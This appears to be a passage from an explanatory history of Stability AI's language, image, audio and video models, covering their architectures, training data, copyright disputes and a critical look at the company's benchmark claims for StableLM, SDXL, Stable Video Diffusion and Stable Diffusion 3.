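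Stability AI's *Introducing Stable LM 3B* said the model outperformed the previous best 3B models and some of the best open 7B ones. The README supports the first claim. The second is slightly overstated, because the model beat several open 7B models but not the leading ones (Llama 2, Falcon and MPT). The company called the release experimental and told developers to fine-tune it before using it in a product.

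Stable LM 2 1.6B followed in January 2024, with about half as many parameters as the model before it. This time Stability AI described the data in full. *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (Bellagente, Tow et al., 2024), which Mostaque co-wrote, listed all 28 sources and how much text came from each. Stability AI trained the model on 2 trillion tokens in seven languages, and three-quarters of the tokens were web text. Training took about 92,000 hours of processor time, worth roughly $322,000 at $3.50 an hour. At the same price, retraining the faulty 7B model had cost about $527,000, based on the hardware and training time that Stability AI reported.

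The report said the model was the best open one under 2B parameters "by a significant margin", but its own results don't quite support that. Those results come from six tests, again a different set.

| Model | Parameters | Average of six tests | School maths problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.8B | 61.3 | 54.8 |
| Stable LM 2, chat version | 1.6B | 49.7 | 34.8 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3B | 47.7 | 12.4 |
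| StableLM-3B-4E1T | 2.8B | 46.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 1.8B | 46.6 | 33.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 2.5B | 46.5 | 17.4 |
| Stable LM 2, base model | 1.6B | 45.3 | 17.4 |

The base model came slightly behind Qwen 1.5, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released earlier in February, after Stable LM 2 launched but before the report came out. The chat version did lead the models under 2B parameters, but only because of the maths test. Without it, Microsoft's Phi-1.5 would have been ahead by 54.7 to 52.7. Nearly half of the examples in the chat version's main round of fine-tuning were maths problems, which probably explains much of its advantage on that test.

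Stable LM 2 did better in conversation. On MT-Bench, where another language model marks a chatbot's answers out of ten, it scored 5.42, slightly more than Falcon-40B-Instruct, a chatbot 25 times its size. Stable LM Zephyr 3B, the chat version of the September model, scored 6.64, close to the 6.86 of Meta's 70B Llama 2 chatbot. A fluent style can raise an MT-Bench score, as can correct content, so these results do not show that the small models knew as much as the large ones.

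The model also ran well on cheap hardware. Bellagente and colleagues measured 127 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads, on a Mac mini with 8 GB of memory while using 11 watts of power. They did this by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the model to under a gigabyte. A small business could run it on an office computer for a narrow job, such as sorting customer messages. It would be a poor choice for answering factual questions. Stability AI's *Introducing Stable LM 2 1.6B* itself warned of "high hallucination rates", meaning that the model often makes things up.

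### The larger models that never came

Stability AI released none of the larger models it had announced at the launch of StableLM. The later README no longer lists the 15B, 30B, 65B and 175B versions. The closest was Stable LM 2 12B, which has 12.1 billion parameters (Stability AI, *Stable LM 2 12B*). It came out in April 2024, less than a month after Mostaque resigned (VentureBeat, *Stability AI brings 12B parameters to Stable LM 2 model update*). Stability AI claimed that the model beat the 70B Llama 2 on some benchmarks. The company's earlier 70B models, including a Japanese one, were adaptations of Llama 2.

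Money is a likely reason. Gizmodo mentioned reports of financial trouble at Stability AI when StableLM launched, and a 70B model would have cost millions of dollars to train. The company also had less to gain from building its own once Meta was giving away Llama 2 in that size.

The 12B model appears to have been the last StableLM model. In August 2026 it was still the newest language model on Stability AI's *News & Updates*. In May 2026 the company's website menu listed image, video, audio and 3D models, but no language models. The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Stable Audio 3.0 with up to six-minute tracks* reported that the company had shifted its focus towards audio since Mostaque left.

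## How did the image, audio and video models work, and how were they received?

DeepFloyd IF, SDXL, Stable Audio, Stable Video Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 3 all work by diffusion, which turns noise into a picture, a sound or a video. Developers add random noise to training examples, and a neural network learns to predict the added noise. To make something new, the computer starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at each step, following the prompt. This is slow on a full-size picture, because a 1024 × 1024 colour image contains about 3.1 million numbers. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind the original Stable Diffusion, described a method that needs less computation, called latent diffusion. A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses the image, diffusion runs on the compressed version, and the autoencoder expands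 the result. SDXL's compressed images contain 65,536 numbers, 48 times fewer than the full-size images.

### DeepFloyd IF

DeepFloyd IF skipped the compression and worked on pixels, starting with a small image to save computation. One network made a 64 × 64 image, a second enlarged it to 256 × 256, and a third to 1024 × 1024. Stability AI did not release the third network, so users had to do the last enlargement with another upscaler, such as one made for Stable Diffusion.

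A large language model, T5-XXL, encoded the prompt's meaning for the image networks. Stability AI credited T5 with the image model's most noticeable skill, putting legible words into pictures. Most image generators of the time produced garbled lettering.

The company also reported an FID score of 6.66 on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. FID compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower scores are better. In July 2023, the company's own SDXL researchers argued that FID was a poor guide to which images people like.

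The model needed expensive hardware. The largest first-stage network had 4.3 billion parameters, which take up 8.6 GB at two bytes each, not counting the language model. According to the project's instructions, it needed a graphics card with 16 GB of memory to reach 256 × 256 pixels, and 24 GB to reach full size with an upscaler. SDXL 1.0 needed only 8 GB, according to Stability AI, so many gaming computers could run it.

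### SDXL

SDXL was a larger version of Stable Diffusion with several practical fixes. Podell, English and colleagues explained in *SDXL* (2023) that the model's denoising network had 2.6 billion parameters, three times as many as earlier versions. The model also used two text encoders, which turn a prompt into numbers, instead of one.

Developers usually discard training images below a minimum size, which would have removed 39% of SDXL's data, or enlarge them, which teaches the model to make blurry pictures. Podell and colleagues' repair was to keep the small images and give the network each image's original height and width. The network learned to associate small sizes with blur, so users could avoid blur by specifying a large size. In a test on a standard image collection, a model trained without the small images had an FID of 43.84. Keeping them improved this to 39.76, and adding the size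 information improved it further to 36.53.

They treated cropping the same way. Earlier versions often cut off the top of a subject's head because the training software had cropped pictures at random to make them square. SDXL received the position of each crop during training. When it generates an image, the software gives it the values for an uncropped picture, and the subject usually appears whole.

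The last addition was an optional second model, the refiner. It adds a little noise to the finished image and removes it again, which improves faces and detailed backgrounds. Using the refiner requires loading two large models into memory, which the researchers hoped to avoid in later work.

Podell and colleagues asked users to pick their favourite from four models' images:

| Model | Share of choices |
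|---|---|
| SDXL with refiner | 48.44% |
| SDXL without refiner | 36.93% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.91% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 6.71% |

People chose one of the two SDXL versions 85% of the time, so the improvement over the older models was clear. But SDXL had the worst FID of the three generations. The researchers concluded that human judgement was the better measure, which is reasonable for a tool meant to please people, although this conclusion also favoured their own model.

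An early version of SDXL won 54.9% of 17,153 comparisons against Midjourney 5.1, a popular closed image generator. Stability AI paid online workers to judge which image followed the prompt better, so the result doesn't show that people found SDXL's images more attractive. The test also used only five prompts from each category of a public benchmark.

Before the 1.0 release, Stability AI spent weeks collecting preferences from people who tried experimental versions on its Discord server. The company said that people preferred the resulting model to other open models and that it was easier to fine-tune. Outsiders later published many modified versions, which supports the claim about fine-tuning.

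Podell and colleagues acknowledged that SDXL still struggled with hands and long text, and that it sometimes mixed up the parts of a prompt. When asked for a penguin with a blue hat and red gloves, it drew a red hat and blue gloves. Justin Maier runs Civitai, a site where people share altered image models. He told VentureBeat in December 2023 that Stability AI had made SDXL worse at anatomy by removing adult images from its training data, according to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*. People later made the same complaint much more loudly about Stable Diffusion 3.

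### Stable Audio and the copyright disputes

Stable Audio applied latent diffusion to sound. Earlier audio diffusion models usually learned from fixed-length clips cut at random from longer recordings, so their music could begin or end in the middle of a phrase. Stable Audio's main innovation, described by Evans, Carr and colleagues (2024) in *Fast Timing-Conditioned Latent Audio Diffusion*, was to give the network each clip's start time and the length of the whole recording, both in seconds. A 95-second clip that started 14 seconds into a three-minute song would carry the numbers 14 and 180.

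Users set the same two numbers when they generate a track. If they set the start to 0 and the length to 30 seconds, the model makes 30 seconds of sound followed by 65 seconds of silence, which the software can trim. Because the model has learned where each clip came in its recording, it can also produce music with an introduction, a development and an ending. It took eight seconds to make 95 seconds of stereo sound on an A100, a data-centre processor.

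Stability AI trained Stable Audio on 806,284 files, or about 19,500 hours of audio, from the stock music library AudioSparx under an agreement between the two companies. Two-thirds of the files were music, and the rest were sound effects and recordings of single instruments. Mostaque presented Stable Audio as a product "in support of music creators" in Stability AI's *Announcing Stable Audio, a product for music & sound generation*. The company also shared revenue with the rights holders, as The Decoder reported in *Stability AI audio team leader resigns due to disagreement over fair use*.

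Stability AI took a different position on images, arguing that training on copyrighted work without permission was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. Ed Newton-Rex, who led the audio team, resigned over this in November 2023, two months after Stable Audio's launch. He told the BBC that using creative work without consent was "exploitative" (*AI chief quits over 'exploitative' copyright row*). He praised the company's support for Stable Audio but said the prevailing view on fair use inside the firm had not changed.

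In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, he based his legal argument on competition. US courts consider how a use affects the market for the original work, and a generator can produce pictures or songs that compete with those it learned from. Market harm is only one of four factors that courts weigh, and a company can also argue that learning general patterns from a work is very different from republishing it.

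Stable Audio showed that a generator could be trained on licensed work, at least in music. AudioSparx could supply hundreds of thousands of recordings through one agreement. Images would be harder to license, because no single company represents the owners of the billion captioned web images used to train DeepFloyd IF. A developer could still license a smaller collection and accept a weaker model. Newton-Rex objected to taking work without asking, even if asking was inconvenient.

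The photo agency Getty Images took the dispute over images to the High Court in London, where it sued Stability AI. During the trial in 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK, so the court did not decide whether training on photographs without permission is lawful. In November 2025 the court ruled that the Stable Diffusion models in the case, which included SDXL, were not themselves infringing copies, since their weights did not store Getty's photographs. The judge found limited trademark infringement where earlier versions had reproduced Getty's watermarks, but saw no evidence that anyone in the UK had obtained such an image from SDXL. She later let Getty appeal the copyright ruling.

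### Stable Video Diffusion

Stability AI built its video model on an image model. In *Stable Video Diffusion*, Blattmann, Dockhorn and colleagues (2023) started with Stable Diffusion 2.1, which could already generate images of objects, and added layers that relate each frame to the others. The new layers held 656 million of the network's 1.5 billion parameters. The network was trained first on images, then on a very large set of videos, and finally fine-tuned on a small set of high-quality videos.

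Most of the paper is about choosing the videos for the second stage. The researchers began with what they called "a large collection of raw video data", a description too vague for the videos' owners to know whether their work was included. Software split the videos at scene changes, including slow fades, so that the model would not learn to put cuts in its own clips. This produced 577 million clips, about 212 years of footage. Other models captioned the clips.

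Many of the clips were useless for learning motion because they hardly moved, were ugly, contained too much text or matched their captions badly. To decide how many to remove, the researchers trained small models on data without the worst 12.5%, 25% or 50% of clips on each measure, then asked people which model's videos they preferred. They removed the 25% of clips with the least movement, the 25% with the lowest visual score, the 25% with the most text and the 50% that matched their captions worst. Many clips failed more than one test, so 152 million remained, about 26% of the total.

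In a trial, people preferred a model trained on 2.3 million selected clips to one trained on all 9.8 million from which they came. Selected data also did better when each model was trained on 50 million clips, and the advantage remained after the final fine-tuning. When the researchers tested filtering clips by movement, the model trained on unfiltered clips had the best combined score, but they removed the most static clips anyway because they cared more about visual quality than about following the prompt in that test.

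In November 2023, Stability AI released two models that turned a still picture into a video clip of 14 or 25 frames. Users supplied the picture, which they could make with SDXL, and the model predicted what happened next. At six frames a second, a 25-frame clip lasts about four seconds.

Stability AI said the models surpassed "the leading closed models in user preference studies", referring to Runway's Gen-2 and Pika. Blattmann and colleagues generated 64 starting pictures, had each system animate them, and asked people which clip looked better. To make the comparison fair, they matched the clips' length and size and covered Pika's watermark. People preferred Stable Video Diffusion to both competitors.

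The test supports a narrower claim than the company made. It measured only visual quality, so a clip that looked sharp but barely moved could win. A fine-tuned version of SDXL made all the starting pictures, which may have favored the company's related model. The researchers also used only one motion setting for each rival, though a customer could have tried several.

The Stable Video Diffusion paper listed too little movement as one of the model's faults. It also described the model as slow, memory-intensive and unsuited to long videos. Three months after the launch, OpenAI previewed Sora, a closed model that could make clips of up to a minute, which made Stable Video Diffusion's few seconds look modest.

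The model was more useful as a starting point for other work. Blattmann and colleagues fine-tuned it to show an object from all sides, much like a video from a camera circling it. The fine-tuning took about 16 hours on eight processors, and the results were competitive with those of specialised systems, one of which had needed four days of training. This is a strong case for releasing weights, because a small laboratory could afford the fine-tuning but not the original training.

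### Stable Diffusion 3

Mostaque called Stable Diffusion 3 "the real successor to the original Stable Diffusion" in VentureBeat's *Stable Diffusion 3.0 debuts new diffusion transformation architecture*. The model combined a diffusion transformer with flow matching, both fairly new techniques.

A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. The SDXL team had briefly tried transformers in 2023 and found no immediate benefit. In March, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) described the new design. The words of the prompt and the patches of the image have separate weights, but they exchange information in every layer. In SDXL, the image network used the prompt, but the prompt's representation stayed fixed. The two-way exchange helps the model spell words and match colours to the right objects.

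Flow matching changes the path between noise and image. Stable Diffusion 3 uses a version called rectified flow, in which the path is a straight line:

z = (1 − t)x + tε

Here x is the compressed image, ε is pure noise and t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0.5 the mixture is half image and half noise. The network learns the direction of the line, ε − x, and generates a picture by starting from noise and moving in the opposite direction. One step would be enough if the path were straight, but it bends because the same noisy mixture could have come from many different images and the network has to predict an average.

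The straight line did not help much by itself. Esser and colleagues compared 61 training recipes and ranked them over 24 settings. The plain straight-line version had an average rank of 5.67, worse than the 2.88 of the method behind earlier Stable Diffusion models. The middle of the path is the hardest part to learn, because near either end a simple average is already a good guess. Training more often on the middle improved the average rank to 1.54, the best of all.

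They also had another model write detailed captions for half of the training images and kept four times as many numbers in the compressed image to preserve fine detail. They tested the result on GenEval, which uses software to check whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and place, and gives a score from 0 to 1.

| Model | Overall | Counting | Position | Colour on the right object |
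|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| DeepFloyd IF, largest version | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, 2B, before final tuning | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, 8B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The 8B model beat OpenAI's DALL-E 3 overall but was worse at placing objects. A later technical history, *Image Generation Models* (2026), repeats the overall result. DeepFloyd IF followed instructions better than SDXL, largely because it was better at counting, but it had a stricter licence and needed more powerful hardware.

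The February 2024 preview drew complaints about safety measures before anyone outside the company could test them, including from Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor. Stability AI said it was taking "reasonable steps to prevent the misuse" of the model by bad actors and had introduced "numerous safeguards", but did not list them. PetaPixel's *Stability AI Preview Next-Gen AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion 3* (2024) noted that the announcement discussed safety at length but gave almost no information about the training data. Esser and colleagues were more specific, writing that they had removed sexually explicit images before training. The company had good reason to do this, because earlier image models had enabled abuse.

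Stability AI published the weights of a two-billion-parameter version of Stable Diffusion 3 on 12 June 2024, nearly three months after Mostaque resigned. The company promised realistic hands and faces in *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, but users posted many images of mangled hands and upside-down bodies on Reddit. Images of people lying on grass were especially bad. One user quoted in PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) got one decent image in 20 attempts.

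High scores did not rule out badly drawn bodies, because GenEval checks for objects and colours, and a picture of a person with three arms can still pass. The best results also came from the 8B version, which the company kept on its own services, while the public received a model a quarter of that size.

Many users blamed the filtering of adult images. Maier agreed, arguing that the filtering was meant as "safety for Stability AI", which wanted to avoid liability. The explanation is plausible, because removing nudity also removes many pictures of bare limbs and reclining bodies. The Decoder's *Stability AI apologizes for disappointing Stable Diffusion 3* reported that the model had trouble with poses that were rare in its training data. But 404 Media could not confirm the cause, and the company did not answer its questions. Maier said SDXL's data had also been filtered, but users found the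 bodies it generated much better, so filtering was probably not the whole cause. A proper test would compare two models trained on the same images, one with the filter and one without.

Users of an open model can normally repair such faults by fine-tuning it, but worries about the licence hindered this. On 17 June, Civitai temporarily banned Stable Diffusion 3 models from its site. Maier and the makers of two other popular image tools then started a project to develop their own models.

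In July, Stability AI conceded that the release "didn't meet our community's high expectations" and promised a better one. In October 2024 it released a new family of models, including a large version that anyone could download (Stability AI, *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*).
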